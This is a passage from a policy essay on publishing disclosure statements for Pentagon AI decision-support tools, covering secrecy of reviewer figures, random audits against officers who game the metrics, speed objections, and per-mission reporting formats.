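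The need for secrecy is a serious objection to publishing review times. Suppose a headquarters has 50 reviewers who take 12 minutes per target. Together they can check 250 targets an hour. An enemy who knew both figures could estimate how many decoys would overwhelm the reviewers, and could use them when it expected the reviewers to be busy.

Combining the figures from several commands and publishing them a year late would remove most of their value to an enemy, as would publishing a range instead of a number. Classified annexes can hold the rest. They should always hold the types of error that reviewers miss, because an enemy who learned that officers rarely question a fuel figure would know to falsify fuel figures.

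Critics could fairly object that the jammer and missile results are not a good precedent, since engineers can repair a jammer before the next war while people's habits change slowly. The objection also holds where only a few headquarters use a system. Thunderforge's first users were to be two commands, so a combined figure would come close to describing each of them. In such cases, the public should get the rules and the tester's name, and only the committees should get the numbers.

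A figure for the first weeks of the war with Iran would be safer to release in 2027, but by then the public could no longer use it in debating how to fight that war. The committees would need the figures while the fighting continued.

### Officers who learn to pass the test

People who know what an inspector measures can improve the measurement without improving their work. An officer can leave a file open during lunch to lengthen the recorded review time. A headquarters can plant obvious errors. Reviewers under pressure to catch planted errors can start rejecting everything that looks slightly odd. The statement includes the number of sound items wrongly rejected because such over-rejection would raise it.

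Random audits make the other tricks riskier because the inspectors choose the dates and cases after the fact, and the command learns of the choice too late to tidy up. A small sample is enough to find a common shortcut. If officers approved one target in ten without opening the file, an inspector who drew 30 approvals at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of these. If they did this for one target in a hundred, the inspector would need about 300 approvals for similar odds.

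Audits can't detect an officer who opens every file without reading it. Planting errors in the files can, but experienced reviewers may learn to recognize them, and new test items help only for a while. Some gaming will go undetected, and the Pentagon should not base promotions on the resulting numbers, since that would give officers the strongest reason to distort them.

### Whether reporting slows things down

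Hegseth justified the cuts to the test office partly on grounds of speed. In a memo quoted by Breaking Defense, he wrote that some of the office's functions affected "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". He put the savings at $300 million a year, according to the outlet's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Former defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could get weapons into service sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

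A disclosure statement need not delay deployment. The Pentagon could deploy a system with "not yet tested" in the relevant field, and commanders and Congress would at least know that the testing had not been done.

The seeded-error test would take a modest amount of reviewers' time. At the invented median of 14 minutes per item, the example's 100 test items would take about 23 hours in total, or about 47 minutes for each of the 30 reviewers. Even if the headquarters used models from eight vendors and each vendor released four new versions a year, testing every version would take each reviewer about 25 hours a year. Writing good test items would be the larger burden, because it needs experts who know both the mission and the model, and the test office has few people to spare.

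Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has mapped and then work around it. This is plausible, but they offer it as an argument, not a measured result. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and said nothing about their status. With even a brief public notice, readers would have known whether the "rigorous testing" promised in June had begun.

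The speed objection holds in an emergency. If a model has a dangerous flaw, a command may need to replace it before testing the replacement. The statement should allow that, with a notice to the committees and a time limit to keep the exception from becoming permanent, which could easily happen under current policy. Kane and Chaudhry explain that a Barrier Removal Board created by Hegseth's January strategy can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. The board could presumably also waive a disclosure rule that existed only as Pentagon policy.

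### One format for many missions

Defense One reports that all US combatant commands use Maven, and not only for targeting. A median review time that combined budget queries with strike approvals would be meaningless. The Pentagon should therefore write a statement for each use rather than for each platform. Maven, for example, would have one for target nominations and another for munitions forecasts.

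The same fields can be used for different systems, even though the answers will differ. A ship's defense against incoming missiles might fire by default if nobody acts, and allow only a few seconds per review. An honest description would be that a human is on the loop for the decision to fire. Readers could then judge whether the arrangement suited the threat, which they can't do when a press officer says both the ship and the planning cell have a human in the loop.

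Comparisons between missions would still mislead people. A newspaper could rank commands by review time and put the missile crews last, though they may be doing their job well. The Pentagon could print a sentence of context beside each figure, but readers might skip it.

The Pentagon would also need a rule for which uses require a statement, since its staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents and most of them do office work. The 2024 framework's test, whether the output is a "principal basis" for a risky decision, is a reasonable start but too narrow. An outdated fuel figure can rule out the safest plan without being the principal basis for the decision. A better rule would require a statement whenever an agent's output goes into a target file, a released intelligence report or a plan that a commander will see. Even then, the Pentagon would miss some cases, such as an officer pasting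 a chatbot's summary into an email, and random audits would catch only a few of them.
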